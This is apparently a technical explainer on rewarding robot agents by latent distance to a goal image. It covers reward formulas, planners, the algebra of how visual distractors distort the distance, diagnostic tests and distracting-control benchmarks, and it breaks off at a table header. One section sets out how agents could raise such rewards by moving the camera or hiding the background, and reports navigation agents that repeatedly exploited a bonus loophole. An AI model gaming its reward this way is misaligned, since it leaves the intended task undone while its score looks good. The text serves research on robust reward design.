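# How Visual Distractors Break Rewards Based on Latent Distance to a Goal Image

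## How a goal image becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or a simulated agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward, and for a robot the rule often depends on measurements the robot does not have. For an arm that pushes a block across a table, the rule would need the block's position at every moment, which takes extra sensors or a vision system built for that block. With a goal image, a person instead puts the block where it should end up and photographs it, and a program then scores each new camera image by its closeness to the photograph.

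In the simplest case, a fixed camera views a robot arm and one block on a table, and the goal image is a photograph of the block in the far left corner. The task is finished when the block is where the photograph shows it, regardless of where the arm is. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) used nearly this setup, with a Sawyer robot arm that pushed a puck to the position shown in a goal image using only camera input.

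### From pixels to latents

Nair and colleagues argued against using the summed squared pixel difference between two images as a reward, because two similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as grids of pixels. Suppose the block is dark and the table pale. The difference then comes from the pixels that the block covers in one image but not the other, so it stops changing once the block is completely outside its target outline. The block scores the same at thirty centimetres from the target as at ten, so pushing it closer does not increase the reward. The sum also includes the arm, which may fill far more of the image than the block does.

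The usual remedy is to pass both images through an encoder before comparing them. An encoder e is a neural network that maps an image to a list or grid of numbers, called the latent. If s is the current camera image and g is the goal image, their latents are z = e(s) and z_g = e(g). Ideally, the latent captures where objects are, so the distance between z and z_g shrinks steadily as the block nears its corner.

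In 2018, Nair and colleagues found encouraging evidence for this repair. On a simulated pushing task, they changed only the reward, and the agent learned faster from latent distance than from pixel difference. On a physical arm, their method left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its goal over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that used raw images. That baseline differed in both its input and its reward, so the simulated experiment is the cleaner test of latent distance. Neither experiment introduced a distractor, and the goal images showed the same kind of scene as the observations.

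Performance depends a good deal on what the latent retains. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes its latents from DINOv2, an existing general-purpose vision network trained on large image collections. The system succeeded in 90% of trials on a simulated block-pushing task when it kept DINOv2's output as a 14 × 14 grid of image patches, with 384 numbers per patch. It succeeded in 44% when it used DINOv2's single summary vector for the whole image. Zhou, Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to spatial detail that a single vector loses.

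### The reward formulas

Nair and colleagues rewarded the agent with the negative Euclidean distance between the two latents:

r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

The reward is zero when the latents coincide and falls below zero as they separate. Training uses it to update two more networks, a policy and a value function. The policy takes the current latent z and the goal latent z_g and outputs an action a, such as a small movement of the gripper. The value function, here a Q-function Q(z, a, z_g), estimates the total future reward if the arm takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next moment, so a misleading reward in one situation also distorts the estimates for the situations that lead to it.

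Because the formula needs only two latents, a program can also score old experience against new goals. If the arm pushed the block to the right-hand edge while aiming for the left corner, the program can recompute the reward and use the same recorded movement as practice for reaching the right-hand edge, without a new photograph.

Nair and colleagues also tried a Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared difference in each latent dimension by the variance the encoder gives for that dimension. A dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1 then counts a hundred times as much as one with a standard deviation of 1. This distance was appealing because it has a probabilistic interpretation, in which the highest reward goes to the state that makes the goal latent most probable. But the unweighted distance did significantly better on simulated pushing. Nair and colleagues suspect that very small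 variances produced enormous rewards and made learning harder.

Cosine similarity ignores how long the two latent vectors are and measures only the angle between them:

r = (z · z_g) / (‖z‖ ‖z_g‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) used it to train simulated robots to take up the body poses shown in goal images, in scenes containing only the robot. It worked well there, and training was faster than with a distance learned from scratch. They warn against using it for tasks with objects. It rewards matching the entire goal image, and the robot's own position is the easiest part to match, so the resulting policies neglect the objects. In the pushing task, the arm would move to its pose in the photograph and leave the block alone. Their alternative was a network that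 predicts how many time steps separate two images. An arm can change its pose in a few steps, so differences in pose add little to that count.

A thresholded reward pays only for arrival:

r = 1 if ‖z − z_g‖ < ε, and 0 otherwise

Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Wish You Were Here*, used this form to give the agent positive rewards more often than requiring an exact match of latents would. Their encoders took measurements of the robot's state rather than images, but the same formula applies to images. The value of ε must be chosen carefully because in one of their tasks, plugging a 3.5 mm audio jack into its socket, a robot can come within a small distance of the target configuration and still fail to insert the plug. They used a growing collection of successful end states as goals. They also kept the environment's true success signal for the last step of each attempt, so their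 agents did not learn from latent distance alone.

### How a planner uses the distance

A planner needs no policy. It needs a world model, a network that predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action, and it searches for actions whose predicted outcome lies close to the goal. The quantity to minimise is the terminal cost

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T is the latent that the world model predicts after T steps. Zhou and colleagues search with the cross-entropy method, which runs as follows.

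1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image.
2. Draw a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
3. Run the world model forward through each sequence and compute C for the predicted end state.
4. Keep the few sequences with the lowest cost and move the distribution towards them.
5. Draw a new batch and repeat for a set number of rounds.
6. Carry out the first actions of the plan, take a new camera image, and start again from step 1.

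In a timing test, 100 sequences per round over 10 rounds took 53 seconds on one graphics processor. Step 6 is worth the computing time. In a simulated room divided by a wall with a door, planning once and executing the whole plan succeeded in 74% of trials, while replanning along the way succeeded in 96%.

The cost C compares everything the encoder has registered, without singling out the block. Whether this is appropriate depends on the task. It suits Push-T, the block-pushing test Zhou and colleagues used, because both the T-shaped block and the small disc that pushes it must match the goal image. Their goal images came from the same simulator, and neither the goal images nor the observations contained distractors, so the 90% was measured under clean conditions.

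Later work has applied the same scheme to real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model that learned from 62 hours of unlabelled robot video and then handled objects in new environments by planning towards given subgoals. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it did so on physical Franka arms without task-specific training or reward. This work demonstrated planning and did not set out to measure the effect of distractors.

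The distance can also mislead a planner when no distractor is present. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) used latents from I-JEPA, another pretrained image encoder, to plan a ball's path through two simulated rooms joined by a doorway. Their cost was the mean squared difference between the predicted and goal latents, as in Zhou and colleagues' work. It was a good guide near the goal, but farther away it favoured positions that looked similar to the goal but lay on the wrong side of the wall, and the ball reached its target in 27 of 50 trials. They then trained a small network to reshape the latents before the comparison, using the order of images along successful routes, and the same world model and planner succeeded in 49 of 50. The camera and goal images showed the same clean scene throughout. Any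 loss that a distractor causes therefore has to be measured against performance in a clean scene, which may already be poor.

Nair and colleagues' policy learned from the distance during training and then acted without a reward, taking the goal latent as one of its inputs. A planner, by contrast, recomputes the distance at every decision. If somebody changes the tablecloth after training, the change directly affects the planner's cost, but it can affect the trained policy only through the latents the policy receives.

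### Distractors and the conditions of a test

A distractor is a visual feature that varies but has no bearing on whether the task is done, so the same object can be a distractor in one task and the target in another. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *World Models with Configurable Perception*. With a red block and a blue block on the table, the blue one is a distractor if the instruction is "push the red one" and the target if the instruction is "push the blue one." A goal image does not include an instruction that identifies the target.

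Tests of distractors differ along four lines, and results from one setting often fail to hold in another.

| Condition | What it means | In the pushing task |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Fixed within an attempt, different between attempts | A new tablecloth |
| Dynamic | Changes from frame to frame | A person walking behind the table |
| Present in training | The encoder or world model has met such variation | Training videos with many tablecloths |
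| New at test time | Training images never contained it | One plain cloth in training, a checked one afterwards |
| Shared with the goal image | Photograph and camera view carry the same distractor | Both show the checked cloth |
| Mismatched | They carry different ones, or only one of them has any | Photograph on the plain cloth, attempt on the checked one |
| Beyond the agent's influence | No action changes it | Daylight from a window |
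| Within the agent's influence | Actions can change it | The arm's own final pose, or a mug that it can knock aside |

The arm's pose is hard to classify as a distractor. The agent controls it completely, yet it is irrelevant in the pushing task. In Push-T, the pusher's position is part of the goal, so it is not a distractor. Mendonca and colleagues describe policies that match the robot's pose to the goal image and neglect the object, which means they optimize a distractor that the agent controls.

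A dynamic distractor can hardly ever be shared in the strict sense, because the goal image captures only one moment of it. If the goal image shows a person crossing the background, the camera view will match it for an instant at most, even if the camera view also shows a person crossing.

Training can include the distractor whether or not the goal image does, so a careful experiment deliberately varies its presence in training. Shen and colleagues add one to eight moving look-alikes of the target to three simulated tasks. They test world models trained only on clean scenes and world models trained at the same level of distraction as the test.

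*The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) adds visual distractions to the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks. Agents still receive the true task reward from the simulator, so the distractors affect only what they see. When latent distance is the reward or planning cost, distractors also change the agent's objective. A good score with the true reward is therefore weak evidence that the same encoder would provide a good distance measure.

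### Families of encoder training

How far a distractor moves the latent depends largely on what the encoder learned to do. Encoders with a reconstruction objective, such as the one Nair and colleagues trained, learn to produce latents from which a decoder network can redraw the image. Temporal contrast pulls together the latents of images close in time and pushes others apart. Latent prediction trains the encoder so that a predictor can forecast the next latent without redrawing anything. Augmentation alters training images, for instance by cropping or recolouring them, and trains the encoder to treat the altered and original versions as the same. Action-based objectives train the encoder on the link between images and actions, for example by having a network predict which action led from one image to the next. Task-conditioned encoders take a description of the task along with the image,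 so the same camera view yields different latents for "red block" and "blue block".

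## How irrelevant visual change enters a latent distance

Suppose the goal photograph shows the block on a plain tablecloth, and the robot now works on a checked one. If the encoder's latent depends on both the block and the cloth, its distance to the goal latent includes the difference in cloth as well as the difference in the block's position. We can use algebra to see when the difference in cloth matters.

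### The task part and the distractor part

Write each latent as the sum of a task part u, which changes when the block moves, and a distractor part d, which changes when the cloth, the light or the background changes:

z = u + d  and  z_g = u_g + d_g

Let Δu = u − u_g be the task gap and Δd = d − d_g the distractor gap. The squared distance is then

‖z − z_g‖² = ‖Δu‖² + ‖Δd‖² + 2 Δu · Δd

The task term ‖Δu‖² is what the reward is meant to measure. The distractor term ‖Δd‖² comes from the cloth alone. The cross term 2 Δu · Δd is zero when the two gaps are perpendicular in latent space, for example because the encoder uses separate latent dimensions for the block and the cloth. If the same dimensions respond to both, the cross term can be positive or negative.

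The split is an idealisation, because an encoder is non-linear and a busy cloth can change how strongly the latent responds to the block. But the formula is enough to show most of what goes wrong.

If the task gap has length 1 and the distractor gap has length 2, with no cross term, the distance is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.236. The table shows how different changes affect this distance.

| Change from the starting point | Task gap | Distractor gap | Distance | Reduction |
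|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2.236 | |
| Block moves 0.1 towards the goal | 0.9 | 2 | 2.193 | 0.043 |
| Distractor moves 0.3 towards its goal value | 1 | 1.7 | 1.972 | 0.264 |
| Block reaches the goal | 0 | 2 | 2.000 | 0.236 |

In a clean scene, the 0.1 step would have lowered the distance by the full 0.1. Here it lowers the distance by less than half that, because the distractor gap makes up most of the length of the combined difference. Finishing the entire task lowers the distance less than a 0.3 shift in the distractor does, and still leaves a distance of 2.

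The distractor gap could quite plausibly be larger than the task gap. The latent grid that Zhou and colleagues used has 196 patches. A small block might cover 4 of them, so a misplaced block changes about 8: the 4 where it is and the 4 where it should be. A tablecloth might cover 120. If every changed patch added the same squared difference, the cloth would contribute 15 times as much as the misplaced block. Measurements of robot arms also support this. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observed in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* that the arm fills about half of the patches in images from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks.

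The choice of distance changes the arithmetic somewhat. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planner in V-JEPA 2 uses the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences. If separate numbers in the latent encode the block and the cloth, the L1 distance in the example is 1 + 2 = 3, and moving the block 0.1 closer to its goal lowers the distance by 0.1 whatever the cloth looks like. But a 0.3 shift in the cloth toward its appearance in the goal image still lowers the distance by 0.3.

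### When the distractor is harmless

If the cloth stays the same throughout an attempt and the cross term is zero, the distractor term is constant. In the example it equals 4, so every state has a squared distance of ‖Δu‖² + 4. A state with the block nearer its corner still scores better than one with the block farther away, and taking the square root does not change this order.

The cross-entropy method uses the cost only to rank candidate action sequences, so adding the same constant to every cost doesn't change which ones it keeps. A static distractor that differs from the goal image can therefore leave a planner's choices unchanged, provided that the encoder keeps the distractor separate from the task and the world model predicts the distractor correctly. Under several common conditions, however, the distractor can change those choices.

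A thresholded reward is one of them. With a distractor gap of 2, the distance never falls below 2, so an ε of 1, sensible on the plain cloth, would never produce a reward on the checked one. Raising ε to 2.1 allows a reward when the task gap is below √(2.1² − 2²) ≈ 0.64. But on the plain cloth, the same threshold would accept a block 2.1 units from its target, so no single ε suits both cloths.

Cosine similarity fails in a different way, because a change in the background can move the best-scoring position past the target. Suppose the latent is (u, c), where u is the block's position and c represents the cloth, and the goal latent is (1, 1). On the plain cloth, c is 1 and the similarity reaches its maximum of 1 at the target, u = 1. On the checked cloth, c is 2. A block at the target then has the latent (1, 2) and a similarity of 0.949, while a block pushed too far, to u = 2, has the latent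 (2, 2), which points in the same direction as the goal and has a similarity of 1. The squared distance on the checked cloth, (u − 1)² + 1, is still lowest at the target.

Tests in clean scenes would not reveal the difference. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) compared cosine and squared Euclidean scoring over 421 matched goal settings without distractors. Four of its five encoders could guide a planner equally far ahead under either score, and the fifth could not guide it as far under Euclidean scoring.

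Because of the cross term, the squared distance too can increase as the block moves toward its target, even if the distractor never moves. If the gaps are still 1 for the block and 2 for the cloth, but the two differences point partly in opposite directions, at an angle of 120 degrees, the squared distance is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. Moving the block 0.1 closer to its target raises it to 0.81 + 4 − 1.8 = 3.01. The squared distance is lowest when the block is one unit from its target, because there the block's error cancels as much of the cloth's difference as it can.

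Dynamic distractors remove the protection because they make the distractor term change over time. When a person walks behind the table, the distance rises and falls even if the block doesn't move. Between two camera images taken a second apart, the person may change the distance by 0.264 and the push may change it by 0.043.

### The error in value learning

An agent that learns by reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, and this makes it more sensitive than a planner that only sorts end states. In symbols, the training target for the value function of Nair and colleagues is

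r + γ max Q(z′, a′, z_g), with r = −‖z′ − z_g‖

where z′ is the latent of the next image, a′ ranges over the possible next actions and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.99, so that a reward received at every step for ever adds up to 100 times its size. In a clean scene, holding the block at its target is worth 0 and holding it one unit away is worth −100. With a constant distractor gap of 2, the same two situations are worth −200 and −223.6. The values are much lower, and the difference between success and failure has shrunk from 100 to 23.6. The value network has to learn this smaller difference against a larger background.

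A constant distractor gap can even reverse the order of two behaviours. Suppose that over two steps one behaviour leaves task gaps of 0 and 1.1, while another leaves 0.6 and 0.6. Without a distractor, their summed distances are 1.1 and 1.2, so the agent should prefer the first behaviour, which puts the block on target once. With a distractor gap of 2, the sums are 4.28 and 4.18, so the agent prefers the second. This happens because the square root in the distance reduces the effect of small task gaps when the distractor gap is large. A squared-distance reward would add the same constant to each step, so the distractor would not change how it ranks attempts of equal length.

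A dynamic distractor adds noise to the reward. If the person in the background appears at random moments, the noise averages out over many visits to similar situations. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing swings of 0.264 to the size of a 0.043 signal takes about 38 samples of each situation, which is a lot of pushing for a physical robot. If the distractor instead follows a pattern, such as daylight that fades during each working session, averaging does not remove its effect. The reward then favours whatever the robot tends to do while the light resembles the light in the goal image.

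Practising with substitute goals can hide the problem during training. Nair and colleagues took half of their practice goals from later images of the same attempt and drew the other half at random from a Gaussian fitted to the encoder's latents. Under a static distractor, a later image of the same attempt shows the same cloth, so its distractor gap is zero. A randomly drawn goal can combine any block position with any cloth, because the Gaussian treats every latent dimension as independent. The distractor would therefore distort the reward for only half of the practice goals, and a new goal photograph at test time could show either the same cloth or a different one. Nair and colleagues used scenes without distractors, so they did not measure this effect.

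### The error in a planner

A planner compares predicted futures, so a distractor that is the same in all of them need not affect the comparison. The person behind the table, for example, walks the same way whatever the arm does, and every candidate action sequence ends at the same future moment. With perfect predictions and no cross term, the person adds the same amount to every candidate's terminal cost, so a moving distractor that the agent can't influence does no more harm than a static one.

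Learned world models make prediction errors, and because they take the latent and the action together as input, their prediction of the distractor can vary with the action. Nothing in the cost prevents this. Suppose that one candidate sequence moves the block to a task gap of 0.9 and the model predicts a distractor gap of 2.0. Another leaves the block where it is, with a task gap of 1.0, and the model predicts a distractor gap of 1.9. Their costs, the sums of the squared gaps, are 4.81 and 4.61, so the planner ranks the sequence that leaves the block in place first. An error of 0.05 in the predicted distractor gap changes the cost by about 0.2, slightly more than the 0.19 reduction from closing the task gap by 0.1.

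The search procedure makes such accidents more likely. The planner in You et al. samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that score best, and repeats this 30 times. If the distractor predictions vary randomly between candidates, the best-scoring 30 will include many whose distractor error happened to be low, and the next round samples around them.

Some planners, including those of Sakib and colleagues and Alrasheed and colleagues, score a sequence by its closest approach to the goal at any predicted step, not just the final one. A dynamic distractor then affects the ranking even with perfect predictions. If the person in the background happens to match the goal photograph at step two, almost every candidate has its lowest cost at step two, and the planner selects the sequences that have moved the block farthest by then. A sequence that first moves the arm around the block to push it from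 the correct side would lose.

### When the agent can change the distractor

So far the distractor has changed by itself. If the agent's actions can change it, the formula gives the agent an incentive to do so. In the worked example, an agent gains more by closing 0.3 of the distractor gap than by finishing the task. If the reward is given at every step, the agent collects that gain for as long as it keeps the distractor in place.

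A robot with a camera on its wrist could turn the camera so that less of the checked cloth is in view. A mobile robot could choose a viewpoint whose background resembles the goal image. An arm could hide a busy part of the background by stopping in front of it, though this increases the reward only if the arm's latent is closer to the goal latent than the latent of whatever it hides. In each case, the search or training must also discover the behavior, which is easier when the behavior takes one simple movement and the task takes many.

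This argument rests on the formula. The experiments described here do not include an agent that moved its camera or covered its background to reduce a latent distance, but they do include a similar case in which the irrelevant feature is the robot's own arm. Sakib and colleagues positioned the hand and the object separately, in 30 arrangements for each Meta-World task. They compared the latent distance caused by moving only the hand 5 cm with the distance caused by leaving only the object just off target. For the planner they tested, which uses DINOv2 features, the first distance was 2.6 to 14 times the second on all nine object tasks. A planner that minimises this distance can therefore reduce it more by correcting a small hand error than by moving the object onto its target.

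Sakib and colleagues ruled out prediction error by letting the planner try its candidate actions in an exact copy of the simulator, and it still solved none of 72 episodes with objects. The features did contain the object's position, since a simple linear readout could locate it. The observations and goal images were clean and came from the same simulated scenes. Mendonca and colleagues reported a similar failure with cosine similarity in 2021, and the newer result shows that it persists with a stronger encoder and perfect predictions.

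The problem eased when the goal was closer. With the same cost, 65 of the 72 episodes succeeded when the goal was an image 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration. The cost still gave more weight to the arm, but an arm that follows the demonstrated poses also moves the object.

*OVRL-V2* (2023) describes navigation agents that learned to collect a badly designed reward repeatedly. They were trained to reach the place shown in a goal image, with a reward that included a bonus for turning towards the goal within a certain radius of it. The agents learned to enter and leave that radius over and over, because turning away outside it carried no penalty and turning back inside it earned the bonus again. The reward used the agent's true position and heading rather than latents, so the case shows only that agents can learn to exploit such loopholes.

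### Finding the cause of a failed run

A run with a distractor present can fail because the distance ranks states wrongly, because the encoder produces unreliable latents for images that differ from its training images, or because the world model predicts the wrong future. A failed run therefore does not prove that the distance was at fault. Each cause needs a different fix, and researchers have developed tests that remove one or more of them at a time.

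**Cost maps from rendered images.** A simulator can place the object at every allowed position and render an image of each, which the encoder then maps to a latent. The distance from each latent to the goal latent gives a map of the cost without using a world model. Mylonas and Spyropoulos drew such maps for their two-room task, DotWall, and for a U-shaped maze, PointMaze, again without distractors. They used both DINOv2 and I-JEPA to check that the problem was not specific to one encoder. Neither encoder's distance consistently followed the length of the legal route.

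The small network that they trained to repair the distance, the adapter, learned first from attempts that started near the goal, where the unmodified distance worked. For two images e and l from a successful attempt, with l recorded later, the adapter received a penalty of

max(0, m + c(l) − c(e))

where c is the adapted cost and m a margin. The penalty disappears once the later image is cheaper than the earlier one by at least m. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then moved the starting positions outward in bands and repeated the process with the improved cost. On DotWall this took 6,121 attempts, of which 5,721 succeeded. They never gave the adapter the true route lengths.

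Adapting the cost raised success from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze. Both comparisons used identical starts, goals and planner settings, so the change in the cost accounts for the improvement. In DotWall, the unmodified cost failed mostly when a wall separated the start from the goal. It succeeded in 6 of 25 such cases, while the adapted cost succeeded in 24. With the start and goal in the same room, the unmodified cost succeeded in 21 of 25 cases. In PointMaze, both costs solved all 25 cases that needed no detour.

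They also moved the wall and doorway to positions the adapter had not encountered. For pairs of positions in the room opposite the goal, the unmodified distance ranked the nearer one as closer to the goal 48.5% of the time, which is about chance. The adapted distance did so 77.1% of the time. This test compared cost maps and did not run the planner.

The adapter would not necessarily remove a distractor. In each training pair from a successful attempt, both members come from the same attempt and use the same goal image, so a static distractor adds the same amount to both costs and cancels out of the penalty. These pairs therefore do little to train the adapter to ignore a static distractor such as a tablecloth.

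You et al. studied LeWM, a world model that trains its encoder and predictor together. They first mapped the latent distance to the goal in a two-room task similar to DotWall, and found false low points far from the goal. In three failed runs that they examined, the agent's final position was among the lowest 3%, 5% and 30% of positions by latent distance, but was still 83 to 109 pixels from the goal by the shortest route. They then kept the latent distance but replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, which carried out each candidate action sequence and rendered the last image for the unchanged encoder to encode.

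They ran this test with the ordinary latent distance and with the length of the shortest path through a network that links near neighbours among 5,000 training images. The figures below are success rates in per cent over 100 start-goal pairs, with one run per pair.

| Task and number of steps to the goal | Latent distance, learned predictor | Latent distance, simulator | Path distance, learned predictor | Path distance, simulator |
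|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 75 | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Cube, 100 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |
| Push-T, 50 | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 |
| Push-T, 100 | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 |

In the two rooms, perfect prediction did not improve results with the latent distance, but changing the distance solved nearly every case, so the distance was at fault. On Push-T at 50 steps, each repair helped, and the two together helped most. At 100 steps, even the combination failed in 64% of cases, so there was some other cause that neither repair fixed. You et al. suspect moments of contact, when a few millimetres decide whether a gripper holds an object and nearby latents may not reflect the difference.

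They also tested whether the planner had merely been exploiting predicted latents unlike any in training. A version of their cost that kept the penalty for straying from the training latents, but measured straight-line distance between latents, gained at most 14 points over the ordinary latent distance and often lost a few, so the full cost's gain came mainly from measuring distance along a path. All of these tests used clean scenes, with start and goal images from the same training episode, so they don't show how the network would handle images with a new background.

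Alrasheed and colleagues replaced both the learned world model and the encoder with the simulator and the true state. Their planner tried each candidate plan in the simulator and scored it by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target state. With five-step plans and targets five steps ahead, it succeeded in 92% of episodes across sixteen Meta-World tasks. With targets twenty steps ahead and plans still five steps long, success fell to 41%. The learned planner, which predicted with a world model and scored plans by cosine distance between V-JEPA 2.1 latents, succeeded in 40% of episodes on the distant targets.

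The failure here comes from scoring plans by closeness to the target when they are too short to reach it. The encoder and predictor can't be responsible, because the test used neither. A gripper may have to move away from its target position before it can grasp, and scoring a short plan by closeness doesn't reward that move. On eight of the tasks, with targets twenty steps ahead, extending the simulator's plans from five steps to twenty raised success from 3.8% to 46.3% for the same amount of computation. Longer plans also raised the learned planner's success from 16.9% to 29.4%.

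The comparison replaces the prediction and the score together, so it cannot show how much of a failure under distractors comes from the latent distance. On the eight tasks with five-step plans, the learned planner beat the simulator, 16.9% to 3.8%, which suggests that the latent score was sometimes more useful than the plain distance between true positions. The test by You and colleagues changes only the predictor, so it is better for judging a latent distance.

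Moving the target closer helped more than making plans longer. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave the learned planner target images from an expert's attempt, each five steps ahead, success rose from 30% to 76%. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) likewise attributes the limitation to the planner's choice of target, with the world model held fixed.

Alrasheed and colleagues also ran a comparison that resembles a goal mismatch. They took the goal image either from the same episode or from a different reset of the task, where the objects could be in different positions. With thirty-step plans, success was 52% with goal images from the same episode and 32% with those from a different reset. The two images differed in object positions, not in background or lighting, so the comparison tests a mismatch in scene layout and provides little evidence about visual distractors.

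**Unfamiliar images.** An encoder can give arbitrary latents to images unlike those it was trained on. None of the tests above isolates this cause, because they all used either images close to the encoder's training images or encoders trained on broad collections. Nair and colleagues encountered a mild form of the problem when their agent improved and reached situations the encoder had never seen. They continued to train the encoder on images gathered during practice, which improved the results. A new tablecloth could cause the same problem even if the arm stayed in familiar positions.

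In a simulator, one can check this directly by rendering each block position on both the plain and the checked cloth and subtracting the two latents. If the difference is nearly the same for every position, the cloth acts as a fixed shift, and the cost map against the plain goal image shows whether that shift is harmless or has moved the lowest point. If the difference varies with position, the cloth has changed how the encoder represents the block. A second test is to train a linear readout of the block's position on the plain cloth and apply it to the checked one. Large errors would mean that the encoder no longer stores the position in the same form.

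## What distracting-control benchmarks have shown

Most measurements of how distractors affect visual control come from simulated tasks with a known reward. Researchers take a task that agents already solve from camera images, change the background, colours or camera position, and compare the return (the true reward summed over an episode). None of the benchmarks below uses a goal image, so a goal mismatch cannot occur in them.

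### Natural videos behind simple games

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that popular simulators were too simple to prepare agents for real scenes. In Atari games with mostly black screens, they replaced every pure black pixel with a pixel from a driving video, playing the frames in order so that the background moved smoothly. Training and testing used the same 840 videos, so the benchmark tested whether agents could learn with a dynamic distractor present, but not how they would handle unseen backgrounds.

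Zhang and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms on 16 games, and for a few games they added a background of random noise that changed in every frame. Agents scored best on the black background, worse with noise and worst with video. In the game Amidar, two of the algorithms did almost as well with noise as on the black background, but their scores collapsed with video. One possible reason is that a passing car in a video has edges and moves smoothly, like the game's own objects, while noise lacks both features.

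Performance dropped little when the same videos replaced the floor under four simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the agents were ignoring the camera, so they replaced the entire image with noise. Two of the algorithms still learned policies as good as before, because the agents had found a fixed pattern of movement that worked without visual input. Zhang and colleagues left the robot tasks out of their proposed benchmark and recommended the noise test as a check on other tasks. Without this check, a high score under distractors may only mean that the task does not require vision.

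### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues at Google built *The Distracting Control Suite* on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with a small arm, running as a two-legged cheetah, and walking. The suite keeps the original physics and rewards, with a maximum score of 1,000 per episode, and adds three distractors of adjustable strength.

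- **Camera.** A scale β between 0 and 1 limits how far the camera can move. Its angles can change by up to β × 90 degrees, and its distance ranges from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times the original. At β = 0.2, the camera can swing and tilt by up to 18 degrees and can sit 10% closer or 30% farther away.
- **Colour.** The colours of all objects change by up to β in each of the red, green and blue channels.
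- **Background.** Clips from DAVIS, a collection of natural videos, replace the sky behind the agent. The number of clips, up to 60, sets the difficulty. In one experiment the clips are blended with the original sky at an adjustable weight.

Each distractor takes a random value at the start of an episode. In the dynamic setting, the camera and colours then drift at random, and the video plays forwards and backwards without cuts.

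Stone and colleagues tested two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt, each alone and with two forms of random cropping, which shifts the training images slightly. RAD uses one random crop per image, and DrQ averages over two. Every agent trained for 500,000 steps. On the clean tasks, SAC averaged 265 without cropping and 836 with RAD, while QT-Opt with RAD averaged 820. The agents therefore needed cropping to solve the tasks, and the two algorithms did about equally well with it.

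Stone and colleagues trained agents on clean scenes and then added one distractor at a time at test time. The best methods lost half their score at a colour scale of 0.6, a camera scale of 0.2 or a background weight below 0.1. At that background weight, the original sky still contributes more than nine tenths of the background. Whether the distractor stayed fixed or moved during the episode made no visible difference.

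Training with a moving camera or varied backgrounds improved scores under those distractors, but training with random colours hardly helped. As the number of training videos grew, agents did worse on those videos and better on 30 unseen ones. The gain on unseen videos then levelled off, so adding more clips did not close the gap. Dynamic distractors gave higher scores than static ones in this experiment. Stone and colleagues suggest this is because a moving background shows the agent a new variation in every frame instead of one per episode.

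The combined benchmark applies the camera, colour and background distractors together at two levels. The easy level uses camera and colour scales of 0.1 and four background videos, and the medium level uses scales of 0.2 and eight videos. The table gives average returns for the two algorithms with RAD cropping. Its last two columns compare the share of its clean score that QT-Opt would be expected to keep under all three distractors with the share it actually kept. The expected share is the product of the shares it kept under each distractor alone.

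| Setting | SAC with RAD | QT-Opt with RAD | Expected share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 836 | 820 | | |
| Easy, static | 182 | 317 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Easy, dynamic | 270 | 343 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Medium, static | 113 | 165 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Medium, dynamic | 89 | 103 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

In the easy dynamic setting, QT-Opt kept 80% of its clean score with only the camera moving, 97% with only the colours changing and 87% with only the background video. If these effects multiplied, it would keep 68% with all three distractors, but it kept 42%. The combined score was lower than multiplying the separate effects would predict in all 16 combinations of method and setting that Stone and colleagues compared. Robustness to each distractor separately is therefore a poor guide to robustness in scenes with several, which include most real scenes.

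Stone and colleagues also trained a blind baseline, with the camera turned away from the task. In the medium dynamic setting, the other agents barely beat it on average, though results varied widely between tasks. In that setting, the score of QT-Opt with RAD fell from 953 to 25 on the finger task and from 843 to 241 on the cart and pole. Some of the loss may come from the algorithms' settings, which Stone and colleagues took from earlier publications and did not tune for the new conditions.

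These 2021 results are for agents with small encoders of four convolutional layers. They still matter because researchers compare later methods against them.

### Clean training and unfamiliar test scenes

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which trains agents in a fixed, clean scene and changes the scene only at test time. It uses five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four kinds of test. Two randomise the colours of the agent, floor and background, one mildly and one strongly. The other two play natural videos, which replace only the sky in the easy test and everything around the agent, including the floor, in the hard test.

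Hansen and Wang compared their method, SODA, with three existing ones. SODA trains its encoder to map an altered image to the latent of the original. CURL trains its encoder with a contrastive objective, RAD uses random cropping, and PAD keeps adapting its encoder to the images it receives at test time. The figures below are averages of the returns on walker walking, walker standing and cart-pole swing-up after 500,000 training steps.

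| Method | Colours, easy | Colours, hard | Video, easy | Video, hard |
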